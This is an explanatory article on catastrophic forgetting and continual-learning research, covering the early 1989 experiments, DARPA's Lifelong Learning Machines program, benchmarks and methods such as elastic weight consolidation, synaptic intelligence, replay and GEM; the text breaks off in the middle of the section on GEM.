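# Catastrophic forgetting and continual-learning research in the years of DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines program

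## Why neural networks forget, and what DARPA set out to change

Catastrophic forgetting happens when an artificial neural network learns one task well, then abruptly loses it while learning a second. Psychologists described the effect in 1989 as catastrophic interference. Research on overcoming it belongs to the field of continual learning, which means learning a sequence of tasks without free access to the data from earlier ones. The field grew quickly from 2017 to about 2022, and during those years the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a program on the problem called Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M).

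### How new training damages old knowledge

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Each weight sets how strongly one unit of the network acts on another. To train the network, a programmer first chooses a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones on a set of examples. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out, for every weight, how much a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

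$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. During training on task B, $L$ measures errors on task B only, so a step can ruin performance on task A without increasing $L$.

A model with only two weights can show forgetting. Suppose its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and both weights start at zero. Task A is to output 2 when the input is (1, 1). Gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at $w_1 = w_2 = 1$. Task B is to output 3 when the input is (1, 0). The second input is now zero, so only $w_1$ affects the loss, and gradient descent raises it to 3 while $w_2$ stays at 1. The model now solves task B, but its output on task A is 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2. The weights $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$ would have solved both tasks, but training on B doesn't reach them because it never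 changes $w_2$.

It was not obvious that a network with many weights would forget this badly. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues speculated that the many small weight changes made for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on the old ones.

### The experiments of 1989

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a neural network can lose what it has learned when it is trained on something new. In their first experiment, they took a standard network that learned by backpropagation, the usual procedure for computing the gradients in a network with several layers, and taught it the 17 addition facts that involve a one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9). When it knew all of them, they switched to the 17 facts that involve a two and gave it no further practice on the ones.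 Within the first five learning trials on the twos, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%. After 15 trials, the network could answer none of the old problems.

The second experiment was a comparison with people, who also forget. In 1959 the psychologists Barnes and Underwood had asked volunteers to learn a list of pairs, each a nonsense syllable and an adjective (such as *dax* and *regal*). The volunteers then learned a second list that paired the same syllables with different adjectives. Their memory of the first list faded gradually as they practiced the second. Even when they had stopped improving on the second list, they could still recall more than half of the first.

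McCloskey and Cohen put a network through a version of the same procedure. One part of its input represented the word and the other showed which of the two lists was being tested, so the network had the information it needed to keep the lists apart. Even so, its recall of the first list had all but vanished before it gave its first correct answer from the second. For a while the network could give neither the old answer nor the new one, which rules out the mildest reading of the result, that the new answer simply replaces the old one.

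Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in networks that studied items one after another. Ratcliff also found that more learning could make these networks worse at telling studied items from new ones.

These strict early tests counted an old item as lost whenever the network's output was not close enough to the right answer, but a network can fail such a test and still retain some trace of the item. Hetherington and Seidenberg pointed out in 1989 that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn the old material very quickly. Later work found cases where the loss was more severe, and researchers began measuring both how much a network still gets right and how long it takes to relearn the rest.

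### Overlap, and why a bigger network is not the answer

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, argued that the severity of forgetting depends on how much a network's representations overlap. A representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces in the hidden layer, the units between input and output. Backpropagation makes large changes to the weights around highly active units and small changes around nearly silent ones. If an old item and a new item both rely on the same active units, learning the new one changes the weights that the old one depends on.

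French measured the overlap between two activation patterns by taking the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit and averaging over the units. With four units, the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) have an overlap of (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3. The patterns (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) have an overlap of zero, so the network can change its output for one without changing its output for the other.

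To test the idea, French varied the overlap and measured the forgetting. His technique, activation sharpening, slightly raises the activation of the most active hidden units during training and lowers that of all the others, so that each item is represented mainly by a few units. A network with eight hidden units learned eleven associations, then one more, and French counted how many training cycles it needed to relearn one of the original eleven. The standard network took 330 cycles on average. Sharpening one unit reduced this to 81, and sharpening two reduced it to 53. With three units sharpened, the network took 175 cycles, and with four it took 326, almost as many as the standard network. The measured overlap followed broadly the same pattern.

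The best setting makes sense given the number of available patterns. Eight units can form only eight patterns with one active unit, too few for eleven associations, but they can form 28 with two. As a rule of thumb, French suggested sharpening the smallest number of units that gives each item its own pattern.

This is good evidence for the overlap account, though it comes from a tiny network. In a later workshop summary, *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, French reported that sharpening was ineffective on large data sets because there are too few patterns confined to a few units. He also refined the overlap account, saying that forgetting is worst when high overlap coincides with a large error on the new item. This is expected from gradient descent, since a large error means large changes to the weights.

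Reducing overlap has another drawback, because overlap lets a network generalize, that is, apply what it learned about one input to a similar one. A look-up table has no overlap and never forgets, but it is useless for an input it does not contain. In 1991 French considered the trade-off inevitable. Stephan Lewandowsky partly disagreed at the workshop. In his simulations, some ways of reducing overlap, including sharpening, left generalization intact, while others damaged it.

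At the same workshop, Phil Hetherington reported that interference almost disappeared when he trained networks on a large body of similar material before giving them the new items in sequence. Prior learning may therefore explain some of the gap between human and machine in the word-list experiment. Barnes and Underwood's volunteers had a lifetime of language behind them when they learned about *dax*, while McCloskey and Cohen's network had no such background.

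Neural networks can forget the first task even when they are large enough to learn both. French noted that a single new item can erase everything a network has learned, even when the network is nowhere near its storage capacity. Joint training, in which the examples of both tasks are mixed together from the start, shows most clearly that size isn't the problem. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network then learns both tasks. So weights that serve both tasks exist, as they did in the two-weight example, but training on one task after the other fails to find them.

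Joint training therefore serves as the upper bound in most comparisons. It is also the obvious practical fix, and van de Ven and colleagues report that companies tend to retrain their networks from scratch on all the data at regular intervals, despite the expense. This requires keeping all the data and repeating all the computation each time. Continual-learning researchers look for methods that need less storage and computation. One approach, replay, mixes a few stored or generated examples of old tasks into the new training. Another penalizes changes to the weights that earlier tasks depend on, and its best-known example is elastic weight consolidation.

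Any such method must balance stability, which is keeping what the network has learned, against plasticity, which is staying able to learn. Freezing every weight after task A would preserve task A but prevent the network from learning task B, while leaving every weight free leads to the forgetting that McCloskey and Cohen found. Improving stability often reduces plasticity, and vice versa, so a low figure for forgetting means little unless one also knows how well the network learned the new tasks. Giving up stability does not guarantee plasticity, either. Van de Ven and colleagues cite recent work in which networks trained on one task after another became substantially worse at learning new ones.

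### What DARPA asked for

DARPA came to the problem because its military systems had to work in places where nobody could predict what they would encounter. In the launch announcement of March 16, 2017, DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017), program manager Hava Siegelmann explained that preparing a learning system for a new kind of situation meant taking it out of service and retraining it with more data, an approach she called "just not scalable". The announcement does not mention forgetting, but a year later DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018) described the aim as adaptation "without forgetting previous learning".

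New information overwrites a neural network's weights. DARPA's account of this mechanism was loose in places. *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019) states that new information "overwrites the existing training set", but the training set is unchanged, and anyone who still has it can go back to joint training.

L2M's goals also went beyond preventing forgetting. DARPA's program summary *L2M* calls for systems that keep learning while they work, become more expert as they do so, and apply old skills to new situations. The last of these is called transfer. Forward transfer is the effect of learning one task on a later task, as when a pianist picks up the violin faster than someone with no musical training. Backward transfer is the effect of learning a new task on an earlier one, and forgetting is negative backward transfer. A method that prevented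 all forgetting would still fall short of DARPA's goals if it had to learn each new task from scratch.

DARPA planned four years of work in two technical areas. The first was for building complete learning systems and their components. Teams in this area would have to produce a demonstration, in software alone or in a physical system, according to the government technology news site FedScoop. The second was for studying how living things learn and adapt, and whether their methods would carry over to machines. The formal call for proposals followed on April 12, according to *DARPA solicits information for new lifelong machine learning program* (Mishory, 2017).

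The teams that DARPA presented in May 2018 took very different routes:

- The University of California, Irvine, planned to study the brain's double memory system, the hippocampus and the cortex, and to build a system that predicts outcomes by comparing new inputs with stored memories.
- Tufts University looked at regeneration in animals such as salamanders, with a view to robots that can alter their own structure.
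- The University of Wyoming started from memory reconsolidation, the process by which a recalled memory becomes open to change, and wanted a system that uses context to pick out modular memories and recombine them.
- At Columbia University, Hod Lipson's group had already trained a network to reproduce itself. This is harder than it sounds, because the network changes as it learns, and so does the thing it has to reproduce.

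Of these, the Irvine and Wyoming projects were closest to catastrophic forgetting as McCloskey and Cohen had described it, while the work on salamander-like robots was only distantly related. L2M funded a broad range of research on biologically inspired learning, and forgetting was one part of it.

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $19.0 million for L2M in fiscal year 2018, which is only part of the program's total cost. The program then moved to a different budget line. The award notice in SAM Daily's *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)* (2018) covers a single contract, which gave the research institute SRI International $1,066,830 for a first phase and included an option worth $1,097,750 for a second.

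Unlike most academic work on continual learning, L2M required systems to keep learning within "a predetermined set of limits that the system cannot override". In its 2017 announcement, DARPA asked for ways to monitor a system's behavior, restrict how far it can adapt, and intervene when necessary, as part of the first technical area. Such limits matter because a network that learns in the field may change after engineers have tested it, whereas a network with fixed weights stays the same.

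It is less clear how much work went into setting innate limits. The 2018 announcement lists them among the results DARPA expected, but its descriptions of the four university projects are all about memory and adaptation, and none mentions a method for setting limits. DARPA created a separate program for a related concern, defending learning systems against manipulated data. The budget document describes that program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, as growing out of technical challenges encountered in L2M.

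### Two test sequences and three test conditions

To compare methods, researchers need a sequence of tasks that everyone can reproduce. In most early work, they built these sequences from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grayscale images of handwritten digits.

Split MNIST divides the collection by digit into five tasks. The first contains only images of 0 and 1, the second only 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. The network trains on each task in turn and does not return to earlier ones.

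Permuted MNIST keeps all ten digits in every task and scrambles the pixels. For each new task, the experimenter draws one random reordering of the 784 pixel positions in a 28 × 28 image and applies it to every image. The scrambled images look like noise to a person, but a simple network that ignores which pixels are neighbors can learn them about as easily as the originals. The experimenter can therefore create as many tasks as needed, all about equally hard.

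In both sequences, each task stops before the next begins. Real-world data seldom have such sharp boundaries, but some methods rely on them, for example to decide when to store a copy of the network. Van de Ven and colleagues describe a task-free variant in which the mix of digits shifts gradually.

The difficulty of the test depends on both the sequence of tasks and what the network has to work out for itself during testing. In 2018, Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias distinguished three testing conditions that papers had often treated as the same. Suppose a network has finished all five tasks of split MNIST and is shown a 7.

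In the *task-incremental* condition, the experimenter also tells the network which pair an image comes from, such as 6 and 7, so the network only has to choose between those two. It can keep a separate set of output units for each pair and use the label to select the right set. One could even train five separate networks, which would have no forgetting at all. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore argue that the real difficulty here is improving on those five networks, rather than preventing forgetting. A method can do this by using less memory and computation, or by using what it learns on one task to improve its performance on others.

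In the *domain-incremental* condition, the experimenter does not tell the network which task an image comes from, and the network does not need to identify it. The network only decides whether a digit is the first or second of its pair, which in split MNIST means deciding whether it is even or odd. It can correctly answer "second" for a 7 without determining whether the image belongs to the pair 6 and 7 or the pair 2 and 3.

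In the *class-incremental* condition, the network has to say which of the ten digits it sees. As before, it isn't told which task the digit comes from, but now the answer depends on the task. It must tell a 7 from a 1 although it never trained on the two together, because the 1s appeared only in the first task and the 7s only in the fourth.

Permuted MNIST allows the same three conditions. The experimenter can reveal which scrambling is in use and ask for the digit, ask for the digit without revealing the scrambling, or ask for both the digit and the scrambling. With ten scramblings, the third condition has a hundred possible answers.

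## Protecting the weights that earlier tasks need

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues at DeepMind tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on permuted MNIST in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). After a network has learned task A, EWC estimates how much each weight matters to that task. While the network trains on task B, EWC penalizes changes to the weights that matter to task A.

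The idea came partly from neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its neurons grow, and they stay enlarged while it learns other things. If experimenters erase the enlarged connections, the mouse loses the skill. In an artificial neural network, the approach depends on many different settings of the weights solving task B. This is usually true of a large network, so one of those settings probably lies close to the weights that solved task A.

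### From Bayes' rule to a set of springs

Write $\theta$ for all the weights together, and $D_A$ and $D_B$ for the data of the two tasks. One can treat training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Bayes' rule then splits the problem by task:

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B \mid D_A)$$

The first term on the right is the loss on task B with its sign reversed. The second measures how plausible each setting of the weights is after task A. It contains all the information A's data gives about the weights, so anyone who knew it exactly could throw the data away. The third term does not contain $\theta$, so it has no effect on which weights are best. Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote it as $\log p(D_B)$, as did Aich (2021) in a tutorial on the derivation, *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*. Huszár (2017) pointed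 out in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* that this is a harmless mistake.

The difficulty is the second term, which has no usable formula for a neural network. EWC replaces it with an approximation around $\theta^*_A$, the weights at the end of training on A. Training has stopped at a minimum, so the slope there is zero, and the first term that matters in a Taylor expansion is the quadratic one:

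$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta^*_A)^\top H (\theta - \theta^*_A) + \text{constant}$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the function curves in each direction. This step amounts to treating the plausible weights as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution that is centered on the old weights and narrow in directions where a small change would do a lot of damage.

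For a network with a million weights, $H$ has a trillion entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight, and so ignores how the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. It estimates each of these numbers with the Fisher information:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x, \theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right] \text{ at } \theta = \theta^*_A$$

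The average runs over inputs $x$ from task A and over answers $y$ drawn from the network's own predictions. If nudging a weight changes those predictions a lot, its $F_i$ is large. Near a good minimum, the Fisher information approximates the curvature of the loss, and computing it takes only first derivatives, which backpropagation supplies. It is never negative, so the penalty can't fall as a weight moves away from its task A value.

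Strictly, the derivation calls for multiplying $F_i$ by the number of examples in task A. EWC uses an adjustable strength $\lambda$ instead. Reversing the signs, so that the most probable weights are those with the lowest loss, gives

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \, (\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

Each weight now behaves as if a spring of stiffness $F_i$ tied it to its old value, which is why the method is called "elastic."

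A model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows why the penalties for changing each weight need different strengths. Suppose task A has the loss $\frac{1}{2}[10(x-1)^2 + 0.1(y-1)^2]$. Training on it ends at (1, 1), and moving $x$ from there raises the loss a hundred times as much as moving $y$ the same distance. Task B has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(x+y-4)^2$, which is zero whenever the weights add up to 4. Its gradient is the same for both weights, so plain gradient descent from (1, 1) raises them equally and stops at (2, 2).

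EWC uses the curvatures 10 and 0.1 as the stiffnesses of the two springs. With $\lambda = 1$, training settles where the springs balance the pull of task B. Nearly all the movement is in $y$, which has little effect on task A. The last row of the table instead gives both weights a stiffness of 5.05, the average of the two curvatures.

| Training on task B | Final weights | Loss on A | Loss on B |
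|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Plain gradient descent | (2, 2) | 5.05 | 0 |
| EWC | (1.02, 2.80) | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Equal stiffness | (1.28, 1.28) | 0.41 | 1.03 |

Penalizing changes to both weights equally does worse than EWC on both tasks, because it restricts $y$, which was free to move, and lets $x$ move too much. In this toy case EWC also reaches the same solution as joint training, because A's loss is exactly quadratic and has no interaction between the weights, neither of which is true of a real network.

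### Digits and Atari games

The networks behaved much like the toy model when trained on three permuted MNIST tasks in a row. With plain training, they forgot the first task. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved much more of it but left the networks too little freedom to learn the second. Kirkpatrick and colleagues got good performance on both old and new tasks with EWC. Its error rate grew only modestly on longer sequences, whereas earlier attempts with standard training techniques had managed two permutations at most.

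They also compared the Fisher information for pairs of tasks to check whether the network was dividing its weights among them. When two tasks differed by a large scrambling of the pixels, the early layers relied on different weights for each. The layers near the output still shared weights, which makes sense because every version of the task has the same ten digits as its possible outputs.

In the much harder Atari test, a network learned to play video games by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with the game's score as the reward. Each experiment used ten games, which came up one at a time in random order and could return later. Kirkpatrick and colleagues scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so a perfect total was 10. With plain training, the total stayed below 1 and the network never learned to play more than one game, while with EWC it learned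 several.

The agent in this experiment relied on more than EWC. It also had a separate module for recognizing which game was on the screen, some parameters specific to each game, and a short-term store of recent play from each. Its network was about four times the usual size. Telling the agent which game it was playing improved the result only modestly, so the recognition module was not the main limit on its performance.

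Even so, the agent fell short of ten separate networks trained on one game each. Those would have scored close to 10, because the researchers had picked the games from a pool in which a single-game network reaches human level. To find out why the agent fell short, they trained a network on one game and added noise to its weights. Noise that mostly spared the weights with high Fisher information hurt the score less than uniform noise, so the Fisher estimate does identify important weights. But noise confined to directions that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher estimate, did as much harm as the noise that spared the important weights, so EWC was leaving some weights free that the game needed.

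Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the digit result in a paper that reuses the original title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. On permuted and rotated digits, networks trained with the method forgot much less than those given plain training, but learned new tasks slightly less well.

### Synaptic intelligence

EWC measures importance once, after training on a task has finished. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, proposed measuring it during training. At each step, a small change in a weight alters the loss by roughly the gradient times the change. Synaptic intelligence keeps a running sum of these products for every weight:

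$$\omega_k = -\sum_t g_k(t)\, \Delta\theta_k(t)$$

Here $g_k(t)$ is the gradient for weight $k$ at step $t$, and $\Delta\theta_k(t)$ is how far the weight moved in that step. The minus sign makes $\omega_k$ positive when changes to the weight helped lower the loss. If the steps are small, the sums for all the weights add up to the total drop in the loss, so each $\omega_k$ is that weight's share of that drop.

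Credit alone is a poor guide to stiffness, because a weight can earn a lot of it just by traveling a long way. Take task A from the example again, and start training at $x = 0$ and $y = -9$. The loss falls by 5 as $x$ moves to 1, and by another 5 as $y$ moves to 1. The two weights earn equal credit, although $x$ matters a hundred times as much. Synaptic intelligence corrects for this by dividing by the square of the total distance $\Delta_k$ that the weight moved:

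$$\Omega_k = \frac{\omega_k}{\Delta_k^2 + \xi}$$

The small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero when a weight has barely moved. If we ignore it, $x$ gets 5/1 = 5 and $y$ gets 5/100 = 0.05, each half the weight's curvature. The method adds up $\Omega_k$ over all earlier tasks and uses the penalty $c\sum_k \Omega_k(\theta_k - \tilde\theta_k)^2$, where $\tilde\theta_k$ is the weight at the end of the previous task. With the strength $c$ set to 1, this penalty equals EWC's in the example, so training on B ends at the same point.

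The two methods give different results when the curvature changes along the training path, as it does in any real network, because synaptic intelligence reflects the whole path while EWC reflects only the end point. Synaptic intelligence also takes less computation, since it reuses gradients that training already computes, while EWC needs a separate pass after each task. However, training normally estimates the gradient from small batches of examples, and the noise inflates $\omega_k$. Zenke and colleagues usually had to set $c$ below 1 to compensate.

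EWC and synaptic intelligence also differ in a way that depends on how one computes the Fisher information. To save time, programmers often use the correct answers from the training data instead of answers drawn from the network's predictions. This shortcut, called the empirical Fisher, works poorly when the network fits its data well. For a yes-or-no question, if the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, the squared gradient at its output is 0.4² = 0.16. At a probability of 0.99, it is 0.01² = 0.0001, so the second example counts 1/1,600 as much. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, identifies this as a flaw in EWC because later training can still make the network forget the examples it knows best. The problem affects synaptic intelligence less because that method collects gradients from early in training,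 when they are still large.

The two methods performed about equally well on permuted MNIST, where synaptic intelligence was only slightly worse than joint training after ten tasks. Synaptic intelligence also did well on the task-incremental version of split MNIST, where plain training had dropped to chance on the first two pairs of digits by the end. Both methods fail on the class-incremental version.

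Zenke and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and then on five more tasks of ten categories each, protecting the weights that earlier tasks needed. On each later task, the network did as well on unseen images as one trained from scratch on that task alone, and sometimes better. Protecting old weights can therefore help with new tasks when the old tasks are similar and the new data are scarce.

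### Adding a third task

Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggested handling a third task by adding a second penalty, so that one penalty pulls the weights toward their values after task A and the other toward their values after task B. Huszár objected that this counts task A twice, because the values after B were already a compromise between the two tasks.

Suppose the best values of a single weight for tasks A, B and C are 0, 3 and 6, and the curvature is 1 for all three. Joint training would give the average, 3. Training on A gives 0, and training on B with a spring pulling the weight toward 0 gives 1.5. For task C, separate springs to 0 and 1.5 give (6 + 0 + 1.5)/3 = 2.5, which is too close to A's value because task A now has three times as much influence as task B.

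Huszár proposed keeping a single spring, attached to the latest weights, with the stiffnesses of all earlier tasks added together. In the example, a spring to 1.5 with a stiffness of 2 gives (6 + 2 × 1.5)/3 = 3, the right answer. This also uses less memory, because it stores only one set of old weights and one running total of the Fisher information, however many tasks there are. Huszár reported no experiments and acknowledged that tuning $\lambda$ separately for each task could hide the bias.

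Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, turned this into a working method, online EWC. They added a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, that shrinks the old total each time a new task comes in:

$$F^*_k = \gamma F^*_{k-1} + F_k$$

The network is thus designed to forget old tasks gradually, making room for new ones. They also rescaled each task's Fisher information to a common size, because otherwise a task on which the network gives very confident outputs can get more protection than the others.

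They compared the methods on handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, one alphabet at a time. After a single pass, average accuracy was 26% with plain training, 67% with the original EWC and 70% with online EWC, while 50 separate networks averaged 88%. The gap between the two versions of EWC is within the variation from one ordering of the alphabets to another, but online EWC needed to store only 446,000 numbers, compared with 11.1 million for the original.

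Online EWC protects the weights for the oldest tasks less strongly. With the $\gamma$ of 0.95 used in this test, the first alphabet's Fisher information has shrunk to about 8% of its original value by the time the network reaches the fiftieth. This decay made no significant difference to how well the network remembered the first alphabet, but in a very small network trained on permuted MNIST, the original EWC retained the first task better than Online EWC did.

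Neither version of EWC solved the problem of plasticity. When Schwarz and colleagues trained networks on a series of Atari games, a network with either version scored only about half as much on a new game as a fresh network would. A network without EWC did about as well as a fresh one or better. The penalty that preserved the old games was interfering with learning the new one. Schwarz and colleagues therefore let a second network learn each game without any penalty, then trained the protected network to imitate it.

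### Forgetting in fine-tuned language models

Developers first pretrain a large language model on an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it on smaller datasets to give it particular skills or habits. Each round of fine-tuning can damage what the model learned earlier. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies reporting that the damage can extend to reasoning and safety behavior. For example, developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and that training is stored in the same weights as everything else. Testing only the new skill would not reveal that the safety training had weakened, so anyone who fine-tunes a model has reason to repeat the safety tests afterward.

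Weight protection has had mixed results in these larger pretrained models. In *Continuous Learning for Children's ASR*, Ahadzi, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested it on Whisper small, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, while fine-tuning the model on ten successive batches of children's speech. Privacy law can require old recordings of this kind to be deleted. With plain fine-tuning, the share of words the model got wrong rose from 21.4% to 22.3%. With EWC it fell to 21.1%, and synaptic intelligence did nearly as well. This is a real gain, but the batches were very similar, so there was little forgetting to prevent.

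With more varied tasks, EWC can fail badly. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) reports a test on a model that answers questions about images, trained on four tasks in turn. With standard EWC, the model lost 90.66% of what it had gained on the second task. A modified version cut the loss to 27.48%, and the model learned the new tasks almost as well as with standard EWC.

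Pretraining also affects how much a model forgets later. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a small language model of 60 million weights, pretrained with a method that favors regions where the loss is flat. EWC balanced learning and forgetting better in this model than in one with ordinary pretraining. This fits the theory behind EWC, since weights in a flat region can move further before the loss rises much.

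A model with a lower pretraining loss can still forget more during fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared two pretraining algorithms, Muon and AdamW, in about 29,000 fine-tuning runs. Muon always reached the lower pretraining loss, but given enough pretraining data, the models trained with AdamW learned new tasks with less forgetting.

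The fine-tuning method also affects how much a model forgets. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers written by others. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and gets a reward for the good ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion weights both ways on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. The models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less than supervised models with the same level of skill on the new task.

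Their explanation is that a new task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one close to what the model already does. Suppose the task is to name any even digit, and the model currently answers 4 with probability 0.6, 8 with probability 0.3 and 7 with probability 0.1. Rewarding its correct answers removes the 7 and leaves 4 and 8 in their old proportion of two to one. A supervised data set might instead teach it to answer 8 every time. Both solutions always give a correct answer, but the second changes the model's behavior much more.

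Shenfeld and colleagues measured the change with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the example, the divergence is about 0.11 for the first solution and 1.20 for the second, computed as $\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$, where $p$ is the old distribution and $q$ the new one. Among all the distributions that give only correct answers, the one left by discarding the wrong answers has the smallest divergence.

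To test the idea, they trained a small network on a similar odd-or-even task with handwritten digits and measured how much it forgot about pictures of clothing. The KL divergence on the new task, taken in the opposite direction, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. They also worked out which supervised labels would change the small network least, and training on those led to even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the model's answers move, and reinforcement learning is one way to limit that movement. It is still unclear why a shift on the new task should damage the old ones, and they did not test the largest models.

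This is a problem for weight protection because EWC penalizes changes in the weights as a proxy for changes in the network's outputs, and the proxy is loose. In the same small network, the change in the weights accounted for only 58% of the variation in forgetting, even when weighted by the Fisher information as in EWC. Some networks forgot nothing after large changes in their weights, and others forgot after very small ones.

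Marek and colleagues had a language model generate text before fine-tuning, then directly penalized changes in its predictions on that text. This nearly eliminated forgetting, including in a version of Meta's Llama with a billion weights that they taught to write hardware designs. The exception was a network of 6 million weights with no spare capacity, which had trained on 17,000 words or word fragments per weight. It could improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English, while a network that had trained on 20 per weight could improve its Spanish and keep its English.

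## Replaying old examples and separating tasks inside the network

Marek and colleagues preserved a language model's old behavior by holding its predictions steady on text it had generated earlier. This is close to replay, in which a network trains on old and new material together. Lesort (2020), in *Continual Learning*, argues that without replay, a network may be unable to learn to distinguish classes that appeared in separate training sessions, such as the 1s and 7s of split MNIST.

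### What goes into a batch

A replay method needs inputs that represent the old tasks, and labels for them. The inputs can be stored examples, artificial ones, or examples from the new task. The labels can be the original ones or the outputs of a copy of the network saved before the new training.

The copy can supply a single answer for each input or a probability for every possible answer. The probabilities carry more information. If the copy gives an image a 0.9 probability of being a 7 and a 0.1 probability of being a 1, the new network also learns that this 7 looks a little like a 1. Many methods emphasize such resemblances by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With $T = 2$, 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. Training one network to match another's probabilities is called distillation.

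The replayed examples then join the new ones at every training step. Van de Ven and Tolias (2018), in *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning*, used 128 new examples and 128 replayed ones per step, and weighted the two losses by the number of tasks so far, $N$:

$$L = \frac{1}{N} L_{\text{new}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) L_{\text{replay}}$$

During the fifth task, the new examples get a fifth of the weight and the four old tasks share the rest. Each old task supplies 32 of the replayed examples. As the number of tasks grows, each step takes the same amount of computation, but each old task supplies fewer examples.

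### Storing real examples

In *iCaRL*, Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) built a class-incremental image classifier that stores up to a fixed number of images. They tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a limit of 2,000 stored images, or 4% of the training set. The classes share this storage equally, so each has room for 200 images after ten classes but only 20 after a hundred.

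iCaRL chooses the images by comparing their features, the activities in the layer just below the output. It picks images of a class one at a time, always taking the one that brings the average features of its selection closest to the average for the whole class. Because the earliest picks matter most, it can make room for new classes by deleting the images it picked last in each class.

When new classes arrive, the network trains on their images and the stored ones together. The targets are the true labels for the new classes and, for the old classes, the scores that the network gave before this round of training.

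iCaRL classifies an image by comparing its features with the average features of each class's stored images and choosing the class with the nearest average. It doesn't use the network's output units for this step. Training on new classes changes the features, so output weights that once suited an old class may no longer fit. iCaRL avoids this problem by recomputing the averages with the current network.

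When classes arrived ten at a time, iCaRL's accuracy on the classes seen so far averaged 64.1% over the sequence, compared with 44.4% for a network that used distillation but stored no images. When classes arrived two at a time, the averages were 57.0% and 11.7%. Much of the benefit came from the stored images. A version that trained on them without distillation or the special classification rule also averaged 57.0% with two classes at a time, and 58.1% with ten.

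### Using stored examples as a constraint

Training repeatedly on a few stored examples can make a network memorize them. To avoid this, *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced GEM, which uses stored examples to restrict each training step instead of training on them. GEM lowers the loss on the new task only, but does not allow a step that would raise the loss on the stored examples of any earlier task.

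Let $g$ be the gradient on the new task and $g_k$ the gradient on the stored examples of task $k$. A small step against $g$ raises the loss on task $k$ if the inner product $g \cdot g_k$ is negative, meaning that the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. GEM then replaces $g$ with the closest vector that does no such harm:

$$\min_{\tilde g} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g - \tilde g \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde g \cdot g_k \ge 0 \text{ for every earlier task } k$$

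If there is only one earlier task, A, and the gradients conflict, the solution is

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g \cdot g_A}{g_A \cdot g_A}\, g_A$$

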